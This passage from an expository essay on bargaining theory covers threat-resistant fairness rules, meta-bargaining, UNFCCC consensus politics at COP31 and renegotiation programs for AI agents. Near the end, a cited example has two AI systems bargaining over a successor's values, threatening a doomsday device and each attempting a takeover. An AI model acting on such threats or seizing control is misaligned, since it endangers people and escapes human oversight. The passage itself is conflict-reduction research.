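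Diffractor proved that in this case no other rule meets these five conditions: the result is efficient, each agent gets at least what it can secure alone, duplicates of existing actions change nothing, additional actions never hurt agent 2, and options that only destroy payoff have no effect. The proof starts with a game in which agent 2 has a button that produces exactly the ROSE payoffs, and all its other actions give agent 1 at least M − m. Each agent can then secure its ROSE payoff, and since the two add up to M, no other division is possible. Next, agent 2 gains the ability to destroy any amount of either agent's payoff, which by assumption changes nothing. Agent 2 then gains its remaining actions, those that give agent 1 less than M − m. These change nothing either, because agent 2 could already get the same results by pressing the button and destroying some payoff. Finally, agent 2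 loses the button and the destructive options. It can't gain from losing actions, but it can still secure m, so its payoff stays the same and agent 1 gets the rest.

When both agents have actions to choose from, it matters who commits first. Suppose agent 1 does. It commits to an action (or a lottery over actions) and pays agent 2 just enough to respond in the way that is best for the total. The most that agent 1 can keep is

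S1 = max over agent 1's actions of (largest total after any response − agent 2's highest payoff from any response).

Agent 2 then proposes that they both do whatever produces the largest total overall, M, with S1 going to agent 1 and the remaining M − S1 to agent 2. If agent 2 commits first, it gets S2 by the same reasoning and agent 1 gets M − S2. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders:

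R1 = (M + S1 − S2)/2 and R2 = (M − S1 + S2)/2.

For the hot-dog vendors, M is 680. If vendor 1 commits first, it chooses the beach. Vendor 2 could follow and earn 100, so vendor 1 pays it 20 to go to the airport, where it earns 80. Vendor 1 keeps 580. If vendor 2 commits first, it also chooses the beach, where vendor 1 could join it and earn 300. Vendor 1 would earn only 240 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it 60 to go there, which leaves vendor 2 with 140. Vendor 1 then proposes the better arrangement, in which it takes the beach instead. Vendor 2 still ends up with 140, and vendor 1 keeps 540. Averaging the two cases gives (560, 120).

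Under the ROSE value, vendor 2 therefore gets only 20 more than it would earn without any agreement, compared with 140 more under the coco value. Vendor 2 gets little for staying away from the beach, even though it would have gone there for its own profit and not to hurt vendor 1, so a method that discounts threats can also discount ordinary competition.

Diffractor's main theorem is that the ROSE value stays the same if every agent gains the option, alongside any action, to destroy up to some fixed amount of each other agent's payoff without lowering its own. This holds however large the amounts are. If vendor 1 could destroy $1,000 of vendor 2's income, using that power would lower both the largest total and vendor 2's best payoff by $1,000. S1 is the difference between the two, so it would not change.

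The theorem doesn't cover harm that depends on what the other agent does. Suppose vendor 1 can destroy the $1,000 only if vendor 2 goes to the beach. When vendor 1 is at the beach, vendor 2's best response is now the airport, where it earns 80, so S1 rises from 580 to 600 and vendor 1's ROSE value from 560 to 570. Under the coco value, the same power would raise vendor 1's payoff from 440 to 600. Diffractor concedes that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but the benefit depends on what the threatener could get if the other side complied, not on how much harm it could do.

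For larger groups, the ROSE value averages over every order in which the agents could commit. Diffractor first tried treating such games as contests between two coalitions, but this failed for an imaginary group house with a bomb, modelled as a player that loses $1 unless it explodes. Almost every coalition was worse off with the bomb as a member, because the coalition then had to bear the $1 loss. The rule gave the bomb a payoff close to −1, although it could get 0 by blowing up the house. Averaging over orders gives each agent at least what it can secure alone.

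If the agents can't pay each other, the ROSE value has a close connection to the Pareto meet minimum. On the straight frontier between protocols A and B, it selects the point halfway between the most that each agent could demand without driving the other below its fallback. With any fallback that gives neither agent more than its PMM payoff of 1, agent 1 can demand protocol A and agent 2 can demand B, and the halfway point is (2, 2):

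| Fallback | Disagreement point | Nash solution | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1's threat | (−1, −3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Status quo that favours agent 1 | (1, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Status quo that favours agent 1 more | (1.5, 0) | (2.75, 1.25) | (2.25, 1.75) |

In the last row, agent 2 can no longer demand protocol B, because agent 1 would rather keep its 1.5. On a curved frontier there can be several ROSE points, so the agents could also disagree over which one to choose. Each is at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, subject to the loser's right to walk away.

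The table also shows that the ROSE value doesn't really distinguish threats from other fallbacks, since it ignores both agent 1's threat and agent 1's harmless income of 1 from the old arrangement. It also affects only the division, so if agent 1 has committed to its threat and the talks fail, the agents still lose 8.

A commenter objected using the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. The baker gains nothing either way, so under the ROSE value the customer pays one cent. The same commenter suggested that the baker could phone the customer before baking and explain that the ingredients cost $1. If she is sure to want the bread and values it at $1.01 or more, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want it, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. This covers the baker's costs but gives the customer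 almost all the gain. The result also depends on how one describes the sale. If the bread changes hands only when both name the same price, either side can commit to a price first, and the gain is split equally. In Diffractor's own example of such a bargain, a good worth $5 to one side and $13 to the other sells for $9.

A party cannot impose the ROSE value on another, but it can treat its own ROSE payoff as fair and refuse anything lower. This does not settle how firmly it should refuse.

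### Refusing some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting less than one's fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma over four rounds, worth 12 to each player if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If one player thinks (12, 12) is fair and the other thinks (11, 13) is, the first should not accept (11, 13), because that would reward others for claiming a different idea of fairness. But it can accept (10, 11), which gives the other player less than the 12 it could have had and still gives both more than 8.

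A commenter noted that a player could get the same effect by accepting (11, 13) with 80 percent probability and defecting otherwise, which gives the other player exactly 12 on average. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, points out that the probability should be slightly lower, because at 80 percent the other player loses nothing by making the demand.

The standard illustration is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a division of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. It accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer, who would keep $6, expects just under $5. Lower offers work the same way:

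| Offer to responder | Accepted with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Average joint loss, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the reduction below these fractions grows as the offer gets worse, so a proposer always does a little worse by asking for more.

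The first row shows what two honest agents lose if one thinks $6 to $4 is fair and the other insists on equal shares. If they differ by only a cent, the responder refuses about one time in 500 and they lose 2 cents on average, whereas they would lose the full $10 if the responder refused everything below $5. Some loss seems hard to avoid, because according to *Ultimatum game*, an article on the website Arbital, Stuart Armstrong proved that no efficient bargaining solution removes every incentive to lie about one's preferences. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested giving each player the share that the other considers fair for it, which is (11, 12) in the example above. This wastes less than (10, 11), but another commenter objected that each player's payoff then no longer depends on how it treats the other, so it could hurt the other without losing anything itself.

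The same rule covers threats. Let f be what the other side would get from a fair deal, u what it demands for itself and d its fallback payoff. An agent should then accept with a probability just under

(f − d)/(u − d).

If agent 1 commits to its threat, so that failure gives payoffs of (−1, −3), and demands protocol A, agent 2 accepts just under three-quarters of the time. Agent 1 then expects just under 2, no more than it could get without the threat. Agent 2 expects about 0, compared with 1 if it always gave in and −3 if it never did. The side facing a demand can refuse less often when failure is worse for the side making it. In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −100, the fair payoff is 2, and a driver that forces the other to swerve gets 5. The other driver can swerve 97 percent of the time and still leave the demanding driver with less than the fair payoff on average.

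Graded refusal, unlike the other two proposals, needs only a rule for answering offers, so one party can adopt it alone. But the other side must be able to predict that rule. Once the proposer has offered $4, accepting always pays more than refusing, so a policy of refusing makes sense only if it affects what the proposer offers. The party must also know the other side's payoffs. If it knows nothing about them, Samin advises never giving in to a threat.

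A refusal also has to be final. A commenter on Samin's post described a proposer that asks for $9, gets it about half the time and otherwise settles for an equal split, for an average of $7. Samin would reject early offers and apply the rule only to the last one. The commenter who had first raised the problem of repeated offers replied that people sometimes reopen talks for good reasons, such as an alternative that turned out worse than expected, and that a party can't always tell this from a tactic.

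Another commenter, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, questioned whether the rule prevents threats at all, because a threatener has the same reason as its target to adopt a fixed policy. If both adopt one, the threatener will carry out some of its threats.

People in experiments behave a little like this. *Ultimatum game* lists acceptance rates of 96 percent for offers of $5, 79 percent for $4 and only 45 percent for $3. A proposer would therefore expect $4.74 from offering $4 but only $3.15 from offering $3, so people punished very low offers more than the rule requires. They were much more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter had forbidden the proposer to offer more, so they seem to have cared whether the proposer had chosen the low offer.

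Samin draws a similar distinction. In his sense, an action is a threat if an agent takes it, or has made itself the kind of agent that would take it, to change what others do. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not making a threat, because repossession would serve the bank's interests anyway. Whether a harm counts as a threat can therefore depend on how the agent came to want it.

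### Which baseline is fair

Even with this distinction, it is unclear which fallback an agent may fairly bargain from. Suppose agents 1 and 2 live on neighbouring islands, and each would produce 1 if the other did not exist. Agent 1 is the stronger fighter. It spends 0.25 on raids and takes 0.75, while agent 2 spends 0.25 on defence, so agent 1 ends up with 1.5 and agent 2 with 0. Each is doing the best it can for itself, so agent 1 would carry on raiding if the talks failed.

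The economist James Buchanan took the outcome of such a conflict as the starting point for a social contract. According to a summary of his theory on Econlib, people in anarchy waste resources on predation and defence, and they negotiate from the resulting "natural distribution". *Something Troubling in James Buchanan’s Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) quotes a 1975 passage in which Buchanan explicitly allows this distribution to be unequal. The philosopher David Gauthier rejected both this baseline and the threat point. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he argues that the starting position must exclude any advantage that one party gained by making another worse off, a condition he calls the proviso.

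Dividing the gains equally gives (2.75, 1.25) from Buchanan's baseline of (1.5, 0) and (2, 2) from Gauthier's baseline of (1, 1). An equilibrium fallback leads to Buchanan's division because the raids are best responses. The ROSE point is (2.25, 1.75). Graded refusal can support either baseline. Agent 2 always agrees to (2.75, 1.25) if it accepts Buchanan's baseline, but agrees to it just under 40 percent of the time if it accepts Gauthier's. Facts about what the agents would do if the talks failed can't determine which of these policies agent 2 should adopt, so its choice is partly moral.

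Buchanan wrote, in the text published by Econlib, that "we start from here, from where we are", and not from an idealised world whose people had a different history. Agent 1 might refuse to sign a contract that ignored its actual position, although in this example it would still gain 0.5 from (2, 2). Gauthier replies that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideologies, historical accidents and unequal technology. Buchanan's baseline also permits very harsh contracts. According to Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019), he thought it conceptually possible for people to give up their personhood in return for less predation and defence. In *Exchanges with and without the sword*, Meadowcroft (2023) uses slavery to argue that Buchanan's liberal theory was compatible with illiberal outcomes.

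Gauthier's baseline is hard to define, however. He tests whether one party has made another worse off by comparing the second party's situation with what it would expect in the first's absence. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) describes a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to an even crueller one. The slaves are better off than they would be without him, so by this test he has not worsened their situation. The test can also forbid too much. A bounty hunter who returns a wrongdoer to the victim for punishment gains a fee and leaves the wrongdoer worse off, but Hubin and Lambeth think this is permissible. Applying the proviso only where nobody has yet acted unjustly would avoid such cases, but it would then give no guidance to a party whose opponent has already done so.

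## Negotiating the decision rule and the fallback themselves

The agents on neighbouring islands could try to settle which baseline is fair before discussing any protocol. But that negotiation can also fail, so the agents need a fallback for it too.

Most of the fallbacks described so far, such as defecting or carrying out a threat, need nobody's agreement, but the default scheme worth (1, 1) applies only if both agents accepted it beforehand. They have good reason to accept it, but they would find it harder to agree on a default worth (1.5, 0.5), which favours agent 1. Every agreed fallback therefore needs another that applies if the agents never agree on it, which here is mutual defection.

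### Proposing rules instead of outcomes

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), two bargainers propose rules for dividing the gains instead of specific divisions. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) credit this paper with introducing the idea that bargainers may disagree about which solution is fair.

Each bargainer may propose any rule that is risk-sensitive and meets Nash's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and independence of scale. A rule is risk-sensitive, roughly, if a bargainer is never worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

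If the two rules select different outcomes, each bargainer demands the payoff that its own rule gives it. Outcomes that give either bargainer more than it demanded then drop out, and both apply their rules to the remaining outcomes to make new demands.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 can agree on any payoffs (x, y) on or below the curve y = 1 − x², with a fallback of (0, 0). The Nash solution is (0.577, 0.667). Agent 1 would do better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get from any agreement. That maximum is 1 for both agents here, so the rule gives (0.618, 0.618). Agent 1 therefore demands 0.618 and agent 2 demands its Nash payoff of 0.667, but no possible agreement meets both demands.

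After the first cut, agent 1 can get at most 0.618 and agent 2 at most 0.667. Nash's rule still selects the same point, because the product of the gains is still largest there. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now selects a different one, because the maximum has fallen further for agent 1 than for agent 2. Agent 1's demand drops to 0.597 and keeps dropping:

| Round | Agent 1 demands | Agent 2 demands |
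|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.667 |
| Limit | 0.577 | 0.667 |

The example also shows why self-interested agents would propose Nash's rule. If both proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each would get 0.618, but agent 2 could get 0.667 by switching to Nash's rule. If both propose Nash's rule, neither gains by switching, because an agent that switches to a rule more favourable to itself loses the excess through the cuts, and one that switches to a less favourable rule gets less. Van Damme proved that, of all the rules he allows, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

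Nash's rule has this advantage because of his remaining condition, that removing unchosen options must not change the result. Many people have found this condition the least convincing of the four, and Van Damme showed that a much weaker one can replace it.

Repeated cuts may not lead two agents to agree if they can propose any rule. Suppose each proposes a rule that gives it as much as possible, so that both demand 1. No outcome is worth more than 1 to either agent, so the cuts remove nothing. The agents repeat the same demands forever, never agree, and get their fallback payoffs. Van Damme's symmetry condition excludes such one-sided rules, so the agents must accept some idea of fairness before they can argue about the rest. Trockel (2002) later designed a game that allows every bargaining rule and any number of players, and it also leads to the Nash solution.

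Van Damme's procedure can also waste gains, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out. This happens in the example if the agents swap rules, so that agent 1 demands 0.577 and agent 2 demands 0.618. These demands are compatible, so each agent gets what it demanded, although agent 2 could have had 0.667 without reducing agent 1's payoff. Agents that care only about their own payoffs would not make this mistake, but agents with sincere and unselfish ideas of fairness might. Naeve-Steinweg proposed a modified procedure that avoids the problem and still favours Nash's rule.

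However, a different procedure can favour a different rule. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* presents a procedure in which only the egalitarian rule, which gives both agents the same gain, is an equilibrium in every problem. In the example, that rule gives each agent 0.618. Agent 1 would prefer this procedure and agent 2 van Damme's, so they would now disagree about procedures, with as much at stake as in their disagreement about rules.

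Even if the agents agreed to use van Damme's procedure, that would not determine the disagreement point, which the procedure takes as given. Its cuts remove outcomes that are good for one agent or the other, but they never change what the agents get if they fail to agree.

### Raising the fallback step by step

Negotiators can also start from the fallback, or disagreement point, and improve it. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) gives a procedure for doing this when two players propose different rules. Each stage raises the disagreement point, which approaches the efficient frontier.

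The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a simple procedure of this kind in the 1950s. Each agent names the outcome it likes best among those that give the other at least its fallback payoff. The midpoint between the two outcomes, which is what the agents could expect from tossing a coin to choose between them, becomes the new fallback, and the agents repeat the step from there.

With the frontier y = 1 − x² and a fallback of (0, 0), agent 1 names (1, 0) and agent 2 names (0, 1), so the first compromise is (0.5, 0.5). Agent 2 must now get at least 0.5, which leaves agent 1 at most √0.5, or about 0.707. Agent 1 must get at least 0.5, which leaves agent 2 at most 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The midpoint between (0.707, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.75) is about (0.604, 0.625). At x = 0.604 the frontier is y = 0.636, so the second compromise is about 0.01 below it. Further steps lead to about (0.608, 0.630).

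The table shows how much each agent would lose, compared with that final agreement, if the talks broke down after each step:

| Compromises reached | Fallback | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.608 | 0.630 |
| One | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Two | (0.604, 0.625) | 0.004 | 0.005 |

On a straight frontier, one step is enough. In the running example, the fallback is (0, 0) and the agents name protocols A and B. The midpoint is (2, 2), which is already efficient.

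In *The Averaging Mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1997) let agents choose bargaining rules and combined the rules step by step. Each agent does best by choosing the rule that gives it as much as possible, whatever the other does, so it doesn't have to guess how stubborn the other will be. The result is Raiffa's solution. Extreme demands therefore do no harm in this mechanism, although they stall van Damme's procedure.

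Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, proved that the same steps always converge quickly when the agents have no fixed fallback. In his version, if they fail to agree, a fair draw picks one of them to choose the outcome, and that agent must not hurt the other for no benefit to itself. Neither agent would accept less than it can expect from the draw, so they can ignore every outcome that gives either of them less than that, imagine a new draw among the outcomes that remain, and repeat. The remaining outcomes fit into a box whose width and height at least halve each time, so after ten rounds both are less than a thousandth of their original size.

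Soileau's rounds happen only in the agents' reasoning, though, so if the agents fail to agree, they still face the original draw, which is worth (0.5, 0.5) on average in the example. Failure does less harm only if each interim compromise binds the agents before they look for a better one.

Diffractor suggested a similar process for agents that disagree about which of several ROSE points to use. They would bargain over the choice of point, again using the ROSE value. This might also select several points, but each is at least as good for both agents as a coin toss that lets the winner choose, so an agent's worst result should be much better than in the original game. The agents could make these worst results their new fallback and repeat the process. If somebody refused in the third round, everyone would get the fallback reached by then. Agents short of time could stop after ten rounds.

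Diffractor admitted that he had not proved any of this and was particularly unsure how it would work with more than two agents. A commenter objected that the agents approach the frontier without reaching it, so one obstinate agent could still threaten to destroy everything to win the small gain that remains. The threats would then escalate again at the next level. This objection seems right if the agent can undo the earlier rounds, but if those rounds are binding, it can destroy only the remaining gain.

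None of these procedures determines the original fallback, which can matter more than the choice of procedure. Suppose the original fallback gives agent 1 a payoff of 0.5 and agent 2 a payoff of 0. Raiffa's procedure then leads to about (0.770, 0.406) and Nash's rule to about (0.768, 0.411). The two outcomes are now almost the same, but agent 1 gets at least 0.16 more than it would under the same rule from (0, 0). Agent 2 would have good reason to object to this fallback. If the agents negotiated about it, they would need a fallback for that negotiation too.

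### The climate convention's missing voting rule

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty, has 198 parties, who meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The treaty required them to adopt rules of procedure, including rules for making decisions, but they have negotiated for three decades without adopting them.

The obstacle is rule 42 of a 1996 draft, because the parties could not agree on either of its two alternative texts. *Dealing with “Consensus” at the UN Climate Talks* explains that one would let a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting decide after every effort to reach consensus had failed, while the other would require consensus on everything except financial matters.

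Oil producers first objected to voting. According to the online magazine Grist, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies opposed it even as a last resort in 1991, when states were still negotiating the treaty. Down To Earth's *Are UN climate summits a waste of time?* instead traces consensus to the position of oil-exporting countries at the first COP, in 1995. A ban on voting is unusual in the United Nations. The General Assembly and the Security Council both vote, and the parties to some other environmental treaties can too.

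At their sessions, the parties agree to apply the draft rules without rule 42. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* records that they did so again in Belém, Brazil. The UNFCCC's draft report of that meeting (2025) still refers to "the draft rules of procedure being applied". With no voting rule, the parties decide by consensus, so the side that wanted consensus got most of what it wanted without winning the argument over rule 42.

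The parties also did not settle what counts as consensus. The Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025) explains that states often step aside instead of formally opposing a text they dislike, and may state their displeasure for the record before or after its adoption. The conference president has to judge whether a complaint amounts to a formal objection. As an example of how consensus works in practice, Superinteressante's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* (2026) cites Cancún in 2010, where the president declared the final text adopted although Bolivia objected. One state's objection may not be enough to block a text, and texts usually fail because of opposition with more political weight.

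Similarly, in Belém the president declared a decision on climate adaptation adopted while Panama, Uruguay and others were raising their flags to speak. He suspended the session for over an hour, then expressed regret and said he had not known of their requests, but the decision stood. One person can therefore determine whether the fallback applies, which gives a large bloc more protection than a small country.

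### Whom the missing rule favours

If the parties adopt no new decision, earlier decisions remain in force and each state carries on as before. This favours whoever loses least from delay.

A voting rule can affect the outcome even if nobody ever calls a vote. Suppose a large majority of states wants a strong text and a small minority wants a weak one. If each group acts as one agent, the strong text is worth (3, 1) and the weak one (1, 3), as with protocols A and B. If there is no decision, the majority gets 0 and the minority, which is fairly content with the status quo, gets 1. Nash's formula then gives the majority 1.5 and the minority 2.5. If the majority could vote as a last resort, it would pass the strong text whenever consensus failed. The fallback would become (3, 1), and the minority could no longer expect more than 1.

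The minority would block such a rule however often the talks collapsed, because a collapse gives it 1, the same as it would get under voting. If the talks fail one time in five, consensus is worth an average of 1.2 to the majority and 2.2 to the minority, or 3.4 in total. Voting is worth 4 in total, so the majority could compensate the minority for the 1.2 it would lose. But that bargain also needs the minority's consent, and consensus is again the fallback while they discuss it.

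These numbers are invented, and the real division between states is less tidy. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the states that refused were largely those that wanted a stronger text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the parties failed to agree on a "pact" without clear references to fossil fuels. According to Exame's *União Europeia diz não, e COP31 fica sem acordo político* (2026), the European Union, Norway, Panama and several island states, including the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, were among those rejecting the text. The Arab Group, the African Group, China and India accepted it. Superinteressante reports that a bloc led by Saudi Arabia had blocked any mention of oil, coal and gas, so each side vetoed the other's text.

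For the states that refused, the fallback was tolerable partly because a 2023 decision from Dubai calling for a transition away from fossil fuels remained in place. Other states may have lost more, since the pact also called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035, though it did not define the baseline. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the failure and stress that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' positions. The parties still adopted decisions on several other subjects.

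A vote might not have produced a stronger text. Shortly before the end, the conference's president said he saw broad agreement among the great majority of countries. If he was right, a two-thirds vote might have passed the pact over the objections of the Marshall Islands. The veto protects small states whose survival is at stake as well as oil exporters.

Consensus may also make failure more likely by rewarding stubbornness. In a bargaining model by Miettinen, each party can try before every round to commit itself to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than a threshold it chooses, but these attempts sometimes fail. Under these assumptions, unanimity is the only voting rule that leads to inefficient results. The intuition is that under majority rule the others can leave out a party that has committed itself to demanding too much, whereas under unanimity they have to satisfy everybody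 or wait. Both sides of the fossil-fuel dispute have made public statements that resemble such commitments. In Belém, the Arab Group called text targeting any sector of its members' economies "off the table", and in Antalya the EU said it would not endorse a pact that failed to mention fossil fuels.

### Needing consensus to change consensus

After the negotiations in Antalya failed, Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led them, said that "you also need consensus to change consensus", as quoted in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*.

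Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed to allow voting by amending Articles 7 and 18 of the convention itself instead of adopting rule 42. Article 15 lets a three-quarters majority adopt an amendment as a last resort, so in principle the parties could vote to allow voting. But they would first have to take up the proposal, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so states that object to voting could stay outside it. *The COP we need*, a blog post by Goodfellow (2026), reports that the parties held the proposal "in abeyance" at the first plenary meeting in Antalya on 9 November 2026. It stayed on the agenda, but they did not negotiate it.

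A year earlier, Brazil's presidency had tried to make the existing arrangement permanent. It proposed that the draft rules without rule 42 continue to apply automatically unless the parties decided otherwise, so that they would not have to agree on this at every session. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025*, the item would have stayed on future provisional agendas, in abeyance. The Arab Group was open to the proposal, but the EU wanted to keep discussing the matter at COP31, and the presidency concluded that there was no consensus on formalizing the fallback the parties were already using.

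A separate item on decision-making goes back to a proposal that Russia, Belarus and Ukraine made at COP19. Russia said in Belém that its concerns included inconsistent practice and the power of presiding officers. Ukraine withdrew its support for the proposal, and the parties postponed the item to COP31. At COP31 they again failed to reach consensus and applied draft rule 16, which automatically moves unfinished items to the next session, COP32 in Ethiopia in 2027. That rule belongs to the same set of rules that the parties never adopted.

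Pressure for change grew in 2026. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that Panama sent the leaders of the talks an open letter listing a path to simple-majority voting among the points it would not compromise on, and that Peru also raised the voting rule. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, defended consensus by pointing to the Paris Agreement of 2015, but conceded that consensus had fallen short in Antalya and supported seeking outside advice on possible reforms. A state that prefers the present rule can still veto a change to it.

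States that want to move faster can improve their own fallback without asking for a vote. After the parties in Belém failed to agree on fossil fuels, Brazil's presidency announced that it would prepare a roadmap for the transition itself, and Colombia planned a conference on the subject for April 2026. Such efforts don't bind the states that stay away, and the benefits may be small if large producers are among them. But suppose the majority could work together outside the convention and raise its payoff from 0 to 1 when no decision is reached. The fallback would move from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the majority could expect 2 instead of 1.5 from an agreement by consensus. This assumes that the majority can cooperate outside the convention while the talks continue. If it had to leave the talks first, the cooperation would be an outside option, and it wouldn't affect the agreement because it is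 worth less than the 1.5 the majority could already expect.

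## Programs that keep their original plan but try to renegotiate

Agents that act through programs can improve on a fallback with less agreement than the climate talks require, where even a change to the fallback needs everyone's consent. Each agent writes the program it would have submitted anyway, called its default program, and adds instructions to look for a better outcome if the two defaults would produce a bad one. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when self-interested agents would add such instructions, and how well the instructions protect them if their demands clash.

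### Why both agents may insist

In the main example, the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. Slots 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as protocols A and B, slot 3 gives each agent 1, and both get 0 if they name different slots.

Each agent submits a program that reads the other's code and then names a slot. Reading the code prevents a clash only if at least one program responds to what it reads, and each agent may prefer to leave that to the other. Suppose agent 1 thinks agent 2 will submit one of two programs. The firm program always names slot 2. The flexible program names slot 1 if agent 1's text is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. The flexible program is a sensible choice for agent 2, because it gets slot 2 from an opponent that gives in and still gets a meeting with one that never will. Agent 1's payoffs are:

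| Agent 1 submits | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Always slot 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Always slot 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A flexible program of its own | 0 | 1 |

If agent 2 is flexible with probability q, insisting on slot 1 gives agent 1 an average payoff of 3q. No other program can give agent 1 more than 1, however well it analyses agent 2's code, because the flexible program gives way only to the exact text of the insisting program. Agent 1 should therefore insist whenever it thinks q is above 1/3. If agent 2 has similar beliefs about agent 1, both submit firm programs and they don't meet.

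Each program is then the best choice given its owner's beliefs, although both owners' beliefs are wrong. Economists call this a subjective equilibrium. Tennenholtz's program equilibrium is more demanding, since each program must be a best response to the one the other agent actually submits. A guarantee that holds in subjective equilibrium also protects agents that misjudge each other, unlike Rabin's guarantee for players who talk before they play.

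### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation program combines a default program with a renegotiation function, a rule that assigns each outcome a replacement. The replacement must be at least as good for both agents, and for some outcomes it must be better for at least one of them. When the program meets another program, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against the other program and stops there.
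2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both agents' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions give the same replacement, it plays its part in the replacement.
5. If they give different replacements, it does what its default program would have done against the other default.

If both defaults in the Scheduling Game are firm, the outcome predicted in step 2 is a failed meeting. If both renegotiation functions replace a failed meeting with slot 3, both programs name slot 3 and each agent gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults had agreed on slot 1, the programs would have kept it, because no other outcome is at least as good for both agents.

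The exact-copy program defects if the other program's text differs from its own. Renegotiation programs only need a common template, so that each can find the other's default and renegotiation function. The defaults can differ completely, and neither agent has to approve the other's. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. A's default demands half the influence over those values, whatever happens. B's default demands 80 percent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, A and B make the same demands, but after a refusal both propose that they each attempt a takeover without the device. The conflict still happens, but it is much less destructive. If their proposals had not matched, B would have set off the device, even though A had never agreed to that fallback.

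If the other program treats an agent no worse for being willing to renegotiate, the agent seems to lose nothing by wrapping its default in a renegotiation program. If the other program does not renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, both agents do what they would have done anyway. If the proposals match, both do at least as well as they would have under their defaults. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer had earlier named changes of this kind safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), because no agent ends up worse off, however the agents would have played otherwise.

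### Why one proposal each is not enough

The agents can also disagree about the replacement. If agent 1 proposes to replace a failed meeting with slot 1 and agent 2 proposes slot 2, the proposals don't match and both still get 0. Renegotiation has only moved their dispute to a later step. They can fail even if both try to be reasonable, for example if one proposes slot 3 and the other a coin toss between slots 1 and 2. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes two parties that would both rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war, but one accepts only odds that reflect its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only even odds.

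Agents can match more often if each names a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, both programs apply a shared rule, called a selection function, to choose an outcome from the overlap. The rule must never choose an outcome if another one in the overlap is at least as good for both agents and better for one. If the sets do not overlap, the agents fall back on their defaults.

In the running example, suppose mutual insistence would give (0, 0). Agent 1 accepts every outcome that gives agent 2 at most 1, including protocol A at (3, 1). Agent 2 accepts every outcome that gives agent 1 at most 1, including protocol B at (1, 3). Both agents accept only the outcomes that give neither of them more than 1, so the programs choose (1, 1). Agent 1 has not given up its chance of protocol A, because the programs would have chosen (3, 1) if agent 2 had also been willing to accept A.

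The drawback of a fixed set is that an outcome that helps against one opponent can hurt against another. Suppose agent 1 accepts only (0.8, 0.8) and (2, 0.8), which the agents can produce with lotteries that sometimes lead to no agreement. Adding (1, 1) raises agent 1's payoff from 0.8 to 1 if agent 2 accepts only (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 1). But if agent 2 accepts only (2, 0.8) and (1, 1), the selection function might choose (1, 1), and agent 1 would get 1 instead of 2.

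Agent 1 can avoid this by choosing its set based on how agent 2 chooses its own. It would add (1, 1) against the first of these opponents and leave it out against the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation.

### Securing the Pareto meet minimum

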